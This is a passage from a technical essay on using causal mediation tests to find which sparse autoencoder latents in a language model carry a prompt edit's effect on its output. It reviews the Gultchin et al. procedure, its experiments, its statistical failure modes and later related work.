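For example, suppose a feature has the value 4.0 on a held-out prompt. The model given only the original prompt predicts 2.5, an error of 1.5, while the model also given the edit predicts 3.8, an error of 0.2. If this happens consistently, the edit provides information about the feature that the original prompt does not. The held-out cases matter because a model with an extra input can almost always fit the training data better, even if the input is irrelevant.

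The paper is inconsistent about step 3. The text specifies a one-sided Wilcoxon rank-sum test, but the algorithm specifies a one-sided paired difference test. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares the two errors for each case, while a rank-sum test treats the two sets of errors as samples from unrelated cases.

The two tests can give very different p-values. Suppose the first model's errors on five prompts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second model's are each 0.1 lower. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, but the rank-sum test gives about 0.35 because the improvement is small compared with the differences between prompts. The paired signed-rank test is the right choice here, since both models are tested on the same prompts and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

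Both versions test something narrower than the first criterion. The two models predict a feature's average, so the test misses a feature that an edit makes more variable without changing its average. This matters little if the aim is to explain the average outcome.

The lasso step has no guaranteed error rate. A nonzero weight means only that the feature improved the fit by more than the penalty it added, which can happen by chance. The significance level $\alpha$ applies only to the second step. Even there, an analyst has to correct for the number of features, and no conditional independence test is valid for every continuous covariate.

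### What the second regression needs

The lasso can estimate separate weights only if the predicted features vary separately. A small example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose there is one edit, which is either applied or not, and there are no covariates. The edit raises the average of feature 1 from 1 to 3, the average of feature 2 from 2 to 3, and the average outcome from 7 to 12. Each predicted feature takes only two values, so the data provide one equation for two weights:

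$$2\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 5 .$$

If the true weights are 1 and 3, weights of 2.5 and 0 fit equally well once the intercept adjusts, as do weights of 0 and 5. More cases would make the averages more precise but would not provide a second equation.

The lasso selects the solution with the smallest total weight, which is 2.5 and 0 (or slightly less than 2.5, because of the penalty). Algorithm 2 would therefore never test feature 2, even though that feature contributes 3 of the 5 points and feature 1 only 2. The lasso would give the same weights if the true weights were 0 and 5, because it selects the feature that the edit changes more. Rescaling the predicted features to have the same spread would not help, since the two would then be identical and the choice between them arbitrary.

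Now suppose that there is a second type of prompt, on which the same edit has a different effect:

| Prompt type | Edit | Average of feature 1 | Average of feature 2 | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A | Yes | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| B | No | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 4 | 13 |

The type B prompts add the equation $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2 = 10$, and only the true weights, 1 and 3, satisfy both equations. Varied prompts help because the edit changes the two features in different proportions on each type of prompt. If it had raised them by 4 and 2 on type B prompts, the new equation would have been $4\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 10$, which is the first equation doubled.

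In the unedited prompts, each feature differs by 1 between types A and B and the outcome differs by 4, so $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 4$. This equation is correct only if prompt type affects the outcome solely through the listed features. An analyst who doubts that can give each prompt type its own intercept and rely only on the changes that the edit causes.

The same reasoning applies to longer lists. Schur and colleagues state the general requirement for linear models in which the experimental conditions are the only source of variation. To identify $d$ weights, the conditions must move the average features in $d$ independent directions, which requires at least $d$ instruments. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Limited Exogenous Variation* (2018) derives a similar limit for a related class of models. The number of terms cannot exceed the number of values the instrument takes, so a binary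 instrument allows only an intercept and one slope.

Identifying the weights of an SAE's latents generally takes at least as many different interventions as there are latents, but fewer can be enough if only a few weights are nonzero. Schur and colleagues show that if at most $s$ weights are nonzero, the sparsest solution can be the correct one with as few as $2s$ instruments. The factor of two arises because two solutions with $s$ nonzero weights each can differ in up to $2s$ places, and the data must be able to distinguish them. If 20 of 10,000 latents affect the outcome, the minimum falls from 10,000 instruments to 40. Even then, 40 may not be enough, because no number of interventions can separate two latents that always change in proportion. For a lasso to find the right latents, the nonzero weights must also not be too small.

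Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus (2023), in *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation*, show that when there are too few interventions to determine all the weights, an analyst can still recover the projection of the weights onto the directions in which the interventions move the features. With type A prompts alone, this projection is (2, 1), the shortest pair of weights that fits. It correctly predicts the effect of any edit that changes the two features in the ratio 2 to 1. But for an edit that raises only feature 2 by one unit, the true effect is 3, while the projection predicts 1 and the lasso solution predicts 0.

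Ailer and colleagues also combine projections from separate experiments into the estimate they would have obtained by using all the instruments at once. One of their motivating cases is the effect of gut bacteria on health. Gut bacteria include thousands of species, but far fewer antibiotics exist, and giving an animal too many of them together could kill it. An experimenter can run many more interventions on a neural network, but still needs more than one, because the change in the answer after a single edit doesn't show which of the changed features mattered.

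### The image simulation

Gultchin and colleagues tested both algorithms in three experiments. In each, they withheld one intervention and predicted its outcomes. They compared the predictions with those of four standard regression methods, which could use between 10% and 100% of the outcome data available for the withheld intervention, while Algorithm 1 used none. To select mediators, they set $\alpha$ at 0.01 and corrected for the number of tests.

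The first experiment, the image simulation, used 10,000 images of 10 by 10 pixels, each starting from one of five patterns. The four features have weights 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.5. An intervention scattered 1,000 small increases in brightness around one of four locations, and the probability of each location depended on the pattern. The formula for summarising each quarter of the image also depended on the pattern. The same change in brightness could therefore move the features by different amounts on a cross and on a diamond, which is the kind of variation the second regression needs.

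The independence tests flagged features 1, 2 and 3, and the lasso selected features 1 and 4. Only feature 1, the true mediator, is in both sets. Both steps were needed, because each also selected at least one feature that is not a mediator.

Gultchin and colleagues designed this example to illustrate the idea, so the procedure's success on it is not surprising. They also repeated the prediction task with 1,500 random sets of weights, but measured only prediction error, not whether the procedure chose the right features. Algorithm 1 had a lower error than the other methods until those methods could use 30–40% of the outcome data for the new intervention.

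### The headline experiment

The second experiment used the edited headlines. $Z$ was the original headline, $W$ the new word and $X$ the edited headline. Gultchin and colleagues represented all three with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. They grouped the new words into 20 clusters and withheld one cluster as the new intervention.

They calculated 30 candidate features, based on earlier hypotheses about what makes an edit funny. Six were the headline's length, the new word's position, the sentiment of the new word and of the whole headline, and the new word's distance in meaning from the word it replaced and from the rest of the headline. Four more were the new word's distances from the two words on each side, and the last 20 were the whole headline's distances from the centre of each cluster.

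The data set included human ratings of funniness, but Gultchin and colleagues used simulated scores as the outcome because humour is difficult to predict. To simulate the scores, they set a random third of the 30 weights to zero, drew the rest uniformly between −1 and 1, and added noise to the weighted sum. The procedure selected one mediator, the new word's average distance from the rest of the headline, which was correct under their setup. The mean squared error of its predictions was 5.33, well below that of the other methods.

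The correct answer is somewhat uncertain. Gultchin and colleagues list only three features as varying with the new word: its sentiment, its distance from the word it replaced and its average distance from the rest of the headline. They list the new word's distances from its four neighbours and the edited headline's distances from the cluster centres as not varying, although the new word is used directly to calculate both. If any of these distances does vary with the new word and has a nonzero weight, it is a mediator by the definition, and the procedure missed it.

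### The gene-knockout experiment

The third experiment is the closest in size to a problem with many latents. Gultchin and colleagues began with measurements of 4,511 genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, including 334 candidate transcription factors (genes that regulate other genes). They trained a model to predict the other 4,177 genes from the candidate factors and treated it as the true system. From this model they simulated 10,000 sets of baseline gene activity ($Z$) and then the effects of switching off each of ten transcription factors. They coded $W$ as the number of genes that the switched-off factor regulates.

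Each of the 168 candidate features was the change in a single number summarizing the activity of one module, a group of genes regulated by the same factor. To create the outcome, Gultchin and colleagues ranked the modules by their correlation with $W$, gave nonzero weights to the top 25 and bottom 25, and added noise.

The procedure recovered 92% of the true mediators and had an overall accuracy of 85%. If all 50 weighted modules count as true mediators, it found 46 and missed 4. An accuracy of 85% over 168 modules means about 25 errors, so about 21 were false positives, nearly a third of the roughly 67 modules selected. A procedure that selected nothing would have been 70% accurate. Gultchin and colleagues attribute most of the errors to false positives from the lasso and suggest that a better choice of $\lambda$ would reduce them.

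The experiment was also a weak test of the first criterion. Because the knockouts were independent of baseline activity, Gultchin and colleagues replaced the comparison of two models in Algorithm 2 with a simple test of the Spearman rank correlation between $W$ and each feature. But they had used the same correlation to choose the true mediators, so these were the features the test was most likely to detect.

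The choice of weights also made the task easier because every module that affected the outcome was among those most strongly correlated with the intervention. There were no features like the fourth one in the image simulation, which affects the outcome but does not respond to the intervention. A lasso that made no errors would therefore have found all the mediators by itself, and the second algorithm could help only by removing modules the lasso had selected by mistake.

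The covariates were essential to the regression. The training data covered only eight of the ten knockouts, which provide at most seven independent differences in the average features, far too few to separate 168 weights or even to find 50 nonzero ones among them. The remaining information must have come from how each knockout's effect varied with baseline gene activity. Using this variation was legitimate in the simulation because baseline activity affected the outcome only through the 168 features. In a real organism, it could affect the outcome in many other ways.

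### What simulated outcomes leave untested

In all three experiments, Gultchin and colleagues simulated the outcome as a linear combination of the candidate features plus independent noise, the same model that Algorithm 1 fits. They had good reason to simulate, since counting errors requires knowing the true mediators, and nobody knows those for real funniness or real disease. The experiments therefore show how well the procedure finds mediators when its assumptions about the outcome are true, but not how often those assumptions hold.

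In the experiments, the list of candidates always included every feature that affected the outcome, in the right form. An SAE does not guarantee this, because it reconstructs the activations imperfectly and may spread one concept over several latents. If something missing from the list affects the outcome, a correlated feature on the list may receive its weight. The experiments also did not include an outcome that depends on a combination of features absent from the list.

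The simulations also had no hidden common cause of the features and the outcome, and the intervention affected the outcome only through $X$. Gultchin and colleagues name hidden common causes, direct effects of the intervention, and incomplete lists of features as problems for future work. They expect the method to remain useful if the direct effect of $W$ on $Y$ is weak, but they did not test how weak it must be.

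Most importantly for work on neural networks, each feature with a nonzero weight affected the outcome by construction, so the experiments could not show whether the procedure would select features that predict the outcome without affecting it. A researcher can check this in a network by changing the selected features directly and measuring the output.

### Later work

Gultchin's 2023 thesis includes the method and the same three experiments. Nobody seems to have published work applying the full procedure to a neural network's latents, but later studies address parts of the problem.

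Two of the original researchers, Watson and Silva, returned to the prediction of new interventions with Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*. Algorithm 1 needs measurements of the features under the new intervention, while the later method can predict combinations of interventions that nobody has tried. It requires knowledge of which interventions interact. Suppose there are three interventions, each on or off, and that the first and third do not interact directly. The distribution of the features with all three on is then proportional to a ratio of distributions from other experiments:

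$$p(x; 1,1,1) \propto \frac{p(x; 1,1,0)\; p(x; 0,1,1)}{p(x; 0,1,0)} .$$

In this example, the results of six of the eight possible experiments are enough to work out those of the other two. In simulations based on two biological data sets, the method often predicted new combinations well, although a standard model without this structure did surprisingly well on one of the data sets. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues also simulated their outcomes, but with a nonlinear function of the measured variables. Their method does not select mediators.

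*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) describes the recent method closest to this procedure in its mechanics. The method combines a lasso with conditional independence tests on SAE features, but uses them to find confounders. The text comes before the treatment. For example, an article's topic may influence both the device someone reads it on and whether they share it. The lasso selects features that predict the treatment. A test on held-out data then checks whether the remaining features add any information about the treatment. If they do, the method lowers the lasso penalty and admits more features.

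Zhong and colleagues tested this on real texts with simulated treatments and outcomes. In one test with a true effect of 2, the unadjusted estimate was off by 0.153. Matching treated and untreated texts on all the SAE features reduced the error to 0.036, and matching on the selected features reduced it to 0.031. Selection also raised the share of treated texts that had a match from 0.3% to 15%. However, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 65% of runs instead of 91%, and results were mixed when each text had several confounding topics. The study supports using a lasso and held-out tests to shorten a list of SAE features, but it does not test the selection of mediators.

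*MediEncoder* (2026) learns a small number of mediators from high-dimensional data instead of choosing them from a list. It estimates natural direct and indirect effects, which requires assuming that the treatment does not change any common cause of the mediators and the outcome. A prompt edit could easily violate this assumption, because it changes many early features that may influence both a later feature and the output.

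*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses steering to try to vary features instead of passively observing them. It generates texts in which a chosen SAE feature is strong or weak, then estimates the feature's effect on an outcome. Steering can also change other aspects of the text, so the analysis must adjust for them. Holding a full numerical representation of the text fixed would also fix the chosen feature, leaving no variation in it to study. The method therefore removes the feature from the representation and adjusts only for what remains. The second criterion has the same problem when the list contains near-copies of a latent, because fixing the copies almost fixes the latent itself.

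## When the two criteria pick the wrong features

Gultchin and colleagues tested their procedure only on outcomes that satisfied its assumptions. When those assumptions fail, a feature can meet both criteria without mediating any of the intervention's effect, or fail them while mediating all of it. Small models with known mechanisms show how these errors arise. Unless stated otherwise, the intervention and noise terms in these models are independent with variance 1, and there are no covariates.

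### Effects that bypass the listed features

Suppose an analyst studies city swaps using a feature list that has a seaport feature but no state features. Swaps from Texan to Californian cities often activate the seaport feature, and they also make the model answer Sacramento. The seaport feature therefore meets both criteria, even though the swaps change the answer through the state features missing from the list.

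The simplest model of this situation has one feature:

$$\phi_1 = W + e_1, \qquad Y = W + e_2 .$$

Changing $\phi_1$ by hand would not change $Y$. But the slope of $Y$ on $\phi_1$, their covariance divided by the variance of $\phi_1$, is 1/2 because both depend on $W$. Among cases with the same $W$, only $e_1$ and $e_2$ vary, and they are unrelated, so the slope falls to 0.

This is why the standard test for a mediator checks for a link with the outcome while holding the treatment fixed. Dai and Zheng (2022), in *FDR Controlled Multiple Testing for Union Null Hypotheses*, describe a search for genes that mediate a treatment's effect on a disease. One study tests whether the treatment is associated with a gene's activity, and another whether the gene's activity is associated with the disease among people with the same treatment. Gultchin and colleagues leave $W$ out of the second criterion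 because they assume that $W$ affects $Y$ only through $X$ and that the listed features describe everything in $X$ that matters for $Y$. Under those assumptions, $W$ gives no further information about $Y$ once the analyst knows the features.

Algorithm 1 makes the error larger. It replaces $\phi_1$ with its average given $W$, which here is $W$ itself, and the slope of $Y$ on $W$ is 1. Averaging removes the noise $e_1$, which had been weakening the false association. Adding $W$ to the regression does not help, because $W$ and the predicted feature are the same variable. The analyst must either use the real features alongside $W$, or find several types of prompt on which the edit moves the feature by different amounts while the effect that bypasses the feature stays the same.

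A weak bypassing effect harms prediction less than selection. With $Y = 0.1W + e_2$, the false slope from Algorithm 1 is only 0.1, so predictions are only slightly less accurate. But the feature still depends on $Y$, and with enough data that dependence will be detectable and the feature will be selected as a mediator.

### Hidden common causes

Holding $W$ fixed creates a different risk when an unrecorded variable $U$ influences both the feature and the outcome $Y$. The table shows the slopes from three regressions in this case, in the bypass model, and in a model with both problems. Changing the feature by hand would have no effect on $Y$ in any of these models, so the correct slope is 0.

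| Regression | Bypass: $\phi_1 = W + e_1$, $Y = W + e_2$ | Common cause: $\phi_1 = W + U + e_1$, $Y = U + e_2$ | Both: $\phi_1 = W + U + e_1$, $Y = W + U + e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ on the feature | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $Y$ on the feature, among cases with the same $W$ | **0** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $Y$ on the predicted feature (Algorithm 1) | 1 | **0** | 1 |

Algorithm 1 handles the common cause correctly because $U$ averages out within each intervention. The standard mediation test does worse than a plain regression, since it discards the variation from $W$ and keeps the variation from $U$. When both problems are present, all three regressions give the wrong answer.

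If the analyst can measure $U$ before the intervention, it belongs among the covariates. Randomising the intervention does not remove such a cause. Randomising the mediator too would, but Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that the intervention would then no longer influence the mediator, so nobody could observe that link. Inside a network, an experimenter can study the two links in separate runs, first editing the prompt and recording the feature, then setting the feature and recording the output.

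### What an SAE leaves out

A list of SAE latents is always incomplete, because the latents reproduce only part of the activations $h$. If the edit also changes the remainder $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$, and later layers use $\varepsilon$, part of the effect does not pass through any latent. The remainder can also act like $U$ if it varies with some latent across prompts.

Later layers use the remainder, so replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, which omits it, makes the model worse at predicting text. For SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided the remainder into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it cannot. Adding either part back recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

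*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on how large and how regular the remainder is. The linear prediction of the remainder achieved an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE, so the remainder is partly systematic and an edit could shift it in a consistent direction. Larger dictionaries reduce the remainder, but a curve fitted to SAEs of increasing size levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained. That figure is an extrapolation beyond the sizes in the study, and other methods might do better.

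A small share of the variance can account for a large share of an effect. In one experiment in the survey, researchers split the vectors that represent concepts into two components, the smaller of which held 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped the smaller component between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector. An SAE that explains 95% of the variance might therefore still miss the part that matters for a particular output.

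Changing latents usually leaves the remainder as it was. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes experiments that do this at all 26 layers of a Gemma model, holding each layer's remainder at its value on the unedited prompt, so any change in the output comes from the latents.

This isolates the latents' effect but does not measure how much of the edit's effect bypasses them. To measure that, an experimenter can keep the latents from the original prompt and insert the remainder from the edited one. If the answer changes, some of the edit's effect passes through the remainder, and the list of latents is incomplete. A statistical analysis can address the same gap by adding the remainder's main directions of variation to the list of candidates.

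### Copies and split features

The opposite error, rejecting a true mediator, occurs when the list contains the mediator twice. Suppose the intervention changes a quantity $M$, the outcome is $Y = M + e$, and two features both equal $M$. Neither feature adds information about $Y$ once the other is known, so both fail the second criterion, even though $M$ mediates the whole effect.

The lasso, by contrast, may keep either copy or both, because putting all the weight on one copy or splitting it between them gives the same predictions and the same penalty.

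Latents are more likely to be near-copies than exact copies. Suppose $M$ has variance 1 and each of two latents equals $M$ plus its own noise with variance 0.01. Either latent alone explains 99.0% of the variation that $M$ causes in $Y$, and the two together explain 99.5%. Each latent meets the second criterion, but only by adding half a percentage point. An analyst would need about 1,600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that contribution at the 5% level. About a dozen cases would be enough if the other latent were not on the list.

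Interventions can also miss redundant features. If two features are both on and either is enough to produce an answer, the answer disappears only when both are switched off, so testing them one at a time shows no effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that the usual interventional methods systematically miss such causes.

SAE training encourages a related problem called feature splitting, in which several latents divide up what the network may treat as one feature. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the SAE training objective than the best dictionary of two, so training can favour splitting even when there are no finer features to find. In GPT-2 small, at least ten latents divided up a single two-valued property,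 which of two positions a name occupied in the sentence. Most of these latents were active on separate small sets of prompts.

When an SAE splits a feature into latents that are active on separate prompts, each latent can still meet the second criterion because none is a copy of another, but each is harder to detect than the original feature. Suppose a feature is on in half of all prompts and an SAE splits it into ten latents, each on in 5%. Given the other nine, each latent has a variance of about 0.045, compared with 0.25 for the original feature, so the analyst needs 5.5 times as many cases to detect an effect of the same size. If the SAE also has a latent for the whole feature, that latent equals the sum of the ten. Each of the eleven can then be computed from the others, so they all fail the second criterion.

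### Testing latents in groups

The remedy for copies and splits is to test related latents together. For a group $G$, with $\Phi_G$ for its members and $\Phi_{\setminus G}$ for all other features, the criteria become

$$\Phi_G \not\perp W \mid Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi_G \not\perp Y \mid \{\Phi_{\setminus G},\, Z\}.$$

Copies no longer mask each other's effects, because the test does not fix one member of the group while examining another. In the example with near-copies, the pair explains 99.5% of the variation that $M$ causes in $Y$, while each latent explains half a percent when the other is fixed.

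Analysts can group latents by how similar their directions are or by how their activity is related across prompts. Shi and colleagues report that grouping by joint activity separated latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, but grouping by direction did not. Groups may also be easier to reproduce than individual latents. In one study in the survey, researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, and the latents that did not reappear lay mostly in subspaces that did.

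However, a group can meet both criteria when none of its members does. Suppose the intervention changes feature A, which has no influence on the outcome, and the outcome depends on feature B, which the intervention does not change. The group of A and B depends on both $W$ and $Y$ but carries no effect. A safer version of the first criterion asks whether the intervention changes the group's combined contribution to the outcome,

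$$c_G = \sum_{i \in G} \theta_i\, \phi_i .$$

Here A has zero weight, so $c_G$ depends only on B and the intervention does not change it. The combined contribution also works for copies, because every way of dividing the weight between them gives the same $c_G$, even though the data cannot determine which division is right.

This sum assumes that effects add, which is a poor approximation for some latents. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared the effects of steering several latents at once with predictions from steering them separately, using exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Adding the separate effects left a residual of 0.64 by the study's measure, and allowing for interactions between pairs of latents reduced it to 0.39. In a comparison of six SAEs on other tasks, these errors were almost unrelated to how accurately each SAE reconstructed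 the activations, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the effects add. The most direct way to check is to change the whole group at once and measure the output.

### Absorption

A latent can also represent part of what another latent normally represents. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may not activate on "short", because a latent specific to "short" also represents the initial S. Shi and colleagues call this absorption and give a small model of why training produces it.

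Let $f_1$ be 1 when a word begins with S and 0 otherwise, and let $f_2$ be 1 when the word is "short". The activations are $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Consider an SAE with two latents,

$$z_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad z_2 = f_2,$$

and with decoder directions $w_1$ and $w_2 + \delta w_1$. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of absorption. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$:

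$$z_1 w_1 + z_2 (w_2 + \delta w_1) = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 .$$

But training penalises total activity, which falls as $\delta$ rises. If 10% of words are "short" and another 40% begin with S, the average total is 0.6 without absorption and 0.5 with full absorption. The penalty therefore pushes training towards a general latent that is inactive whenever the specific one is active.

Let the outcome be $Y = f_1$, the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. In terms of the latents, $Y = z_1 + \delta z_2$. Without absorption, the "short" latent has zero weight and fails the second criterion. With any absorption, it has a positive weight and can be a mediator. The two cases involve the same network but different SAEs.

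Switching off the "short" latent would change the output here, because its decoder direction includes part of $w_1$. Its label is misleading, because the latent affects the output through the initial S, not the rest of the word. Shi and colleagues describe such a case in Gemma 2 2B. Switching off a "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (units of the score for each possible next token), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the first-letter direction from the latent.

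The two criteria can also pick latents whose contributions cancel. Replacing "short" with "small" leaves $Y$ at 1, because both words begin with S. Under full absorption, the general latent rises from 0 to 1 and the "short" latent falls from 1 to 0. Both have a weight of 1, so both meet the criteria. Testing them as a group avoids the error, because $z_1 + z_2$ does not change.

### Cancellation without a fault in the SAE

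Features can cancel in this way even when an SAE describes them perfectly. Let $S$ be a signal and $D$ a disturbance, and suppose that

$$\phi_1 = S + D, \qquad \phi_2 = D, \qquad Y = S .$$

The outcome $Y$ equals $\phi_1 - \phi_2$, so a regression gives the features weights of 1 and −1. An intervention that raises $D$ by 1 raises both features by 1. Both features meet the two criteria, but their contributions of 1 and −1 cancel, so $Y$ does not change.

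In a brain-imaging example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so the two sensors get weights of equal size but opposite sign. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could therefore operate in the wrong place. In another example from the paper, a channel with no information about the class received twice the weight of the informative channel. Weighting it this way raised the correlation between the classifier's output and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92.

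A variable like $\phi_2$ is called a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. A model that predicts the disease may still need age, because normal blood pressure rises with age. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the problem affects common methods for explaining machine learning models as well as regression weights.

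Suppressors could arise in a network because it has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. For example, a latent for legal language might also respond somewhat to formality, and a regression would then use a formality latent to subtract that response. An edit that made prompts more formal would change both latents but nothing that depends on legal content.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

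$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is each feature's covariance with the model's prediction, which is correctly zero for the suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms this for a related classification problem. Two popular tests gave the suppressor importance in that problem. One removes features and measures the loss of accuracy, and the other shuffles their values.

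This remedy is incomplete for finding mediators. It removes $\phi_2$, but $\phi_1$ would still pass as a mediator because it covaries with the outcome and responds to the intervention on $D$. Using covariances would also readmit features that merely accompany a mediator, such as the seaport feature, which the second criterion is meant to exclude. It is better to keep the weights and test whether the intervention changes the combined contribution $\phi_1 - \phi_2$. The analyst should also check whether the intervention changes the outcome.

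Even then, the recorded values are the same whether later layers subtract $\phi_2$ from $\phi_1$ or read $S$ from somewhere else. If they subtract, both features are mediators with opposite effects, as with the invented student Ben. If they read $S$ from somewhere else, neither feature has any effect. Raising $\phi_2$ by hand distinguishes the two cases, because $Y$ falls in the first and stays the same in the second.

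Mueller warns more generally that C may not depend on A even when B depends on A and C depends on B. In one example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, where many parallel paths usually connect two units.

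### A feature that moves in some prompts and matters in others

A feature can also fail to mediate the effect because the intervention changes it only in some prompts and it affects the output only in others. Suppose half the prompts are blunt requests and half are letters, and an experimenter adds the word "please" to a random half of each. In blunt requests, adding "please" turns on a politeness feature, but the feature doesn't affect whether the model signs off formally. In letters, the model signs off formally exactly when the feature is on, but the feature is on half the time with or without the added "please".

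| | Blunt requests | Letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the edit on the feature | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Effect of the feature on the sign-off | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Effect of the edit through the feature | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Across all prompts, the edit makes the feature more common and the feature predicts a formal sign-off, so it meets both criteria. But the edit doesn't change the outcome on any prompt. The product of the two average effects is 1/4, while the average of the per-prompt products is 0.

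Recording the type of prompt as a covariate does not by itself fix this. The criteria require each dependence to hold at some value of $Z$, but the two values can differ. The feature still qualifies because it depends on the edit among blunt requests and on the outcome among letters. The analyst must either apply both criteria within each type of prompt or list the politeness feature separately for each type. With separate listings, the version for requests has zero weight and the version for letters does not respond to the edit, so neither qualifies.

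Miles uses an example with this structure to criticize the interventional indirect effects that Loh and colleagues and others estimate. Miles proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero when no individual has an indirect effect. The interventional effect fails this test and can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 in the example. It is defined by replacing each person's mediator with a random draw from the group, so some people whose outcome depends on the mediator receive changes that the treatment caused in others. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) gives a compact version with a hidden variable that separates the two groups, and notes that the effect would be zero only if the analyst observed that variable and held it fixed.

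Other statisticians had argued that such complete separation would be extremely unusual. Miles replies that ruling it out is an extra assumption, and that the measure can have the wrong sign even without complete separation. For example, suppose the edit raises the feature by 1 in half the prompts, where each unit lowers the outcome by 0.1. In the other half, the edit doesn't change the feature, and each unit raises the outcome by 1. The true average effect is −0.05, and the effect isn't positive in any prompt. But the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.45, or about +0.23. In networks, partial separation may well be common, since an edit cannot switch on a feature that is already on.

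*Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen, 2022) reports that applied researchers often estimate an interventional effect but describe it as ordinary mediation. The mistake is easy to make because, under strong assumptions, the same formula gives the value of four different causal effects.

Even within a single prompt, an edit can change a feature that affects the output without affecting the output through that feature. In Miles's example, a mediator has three levels. The treatment moves it between 1 and 2, but the outcome changes only at 3. Similarly, steering a feature to an extreme value may change a model's output when the edit's smaller change to that feature does not. An experimenter should therefore change the feature by the same amount as the edit does on each prompt, then average the results.

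### Alternatives to an indirect effect

Didelez (2026), in *Why we Should Rethink Causal Mediation, and What to Do Instead*, argues that many questions about mediation are really questions about what to do, and that simpler quantities answer them. Someone deciding where to intervene can compare the treatment's total effect on the outcome with the mediator's. They can also use the controlled direct effect, which is the treatment's effect when an experimenter holds the mediator at one chosen value for everyone. In a network, this means applying the edit while a feature is switched off.

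Miles shows that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not always give the indirect effect. Suppose that $Y = W\phi$ and that $\phi$ is always 1. The edit's total effect is 1, and its effect with $\phi$ switched off is 0. The difference is 1, but the indirect effect through $\phi$ is 0 because the edit never changes $\phi$. The "say a capital" features might behave similarly. Without them, swapping Dallas for Oakland might no longer change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, because the model would not be naming capitals. The experiment would show that the features are necessary for the edit's effect, but not that they carry it.

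Didelez also suggests dividing the treatment into components that act by different routes. A drug might contain one ingredient that treats the disease and another whose side effect leads patients to stop taking the drug. A trial with all four combinations of the two ingredients would measure the effect of each without anyone having to set the patients' adherence. Some drugs cannot be divided this way because the active ingredient itself causes the side effect.

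Edits to a prompt are often easier to divide. Swapping Dallas for Oakland changes both the state and whether the city is a port. Houston is a port in Texas, and Fresno is an inland city in California, so four prompts cover every combination:

| | Inland | Port |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas** | Dallas | Houston |
| **California** | Fresno | Oakland |

If the answer changes between the rows but not between the columns, the effect comes from changing the state rather than from changing to a port. Each swap also changes other things, such as the city's size and fame, so a careful experiment would use many cities in each cell.

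## Testing thousands of features without many false findings

If none of 100,000 latents responds to an edit, a test with a 1% false positive rate will still flag about 1,000 of them. An analyst looking for mediators runs two tests on each latent, one for each criterion, so it is less obvious how the errors combine.

### Two ways to fail

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test might reject, such as "this latent does not respond to the edit". The null hypothesis for a mediator is compound, because a feature fails to be a mediator if either link is absent. Shi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects*, divide it into three cases, which are the cells of this table other than the last:

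| | No link to the outcome | Link to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **No link to the intervention** | Neither link, such as a latent for musical terms | Outcome only, such as "say a capital" |
| **Link to the intervention** | Intervention only, such as a seaport latent | Mediator, such as the California latents |

Each test produces a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if there were no link. Each feature has two p-values, $p_W$ for its link to the intervention and $p_Y$ for its link to the outcome. The standard test accepts a feature as a mediator if the larger of the two, $p_{\max} = \max(p_W, p_Y)$, is at or below a threshold $t$.

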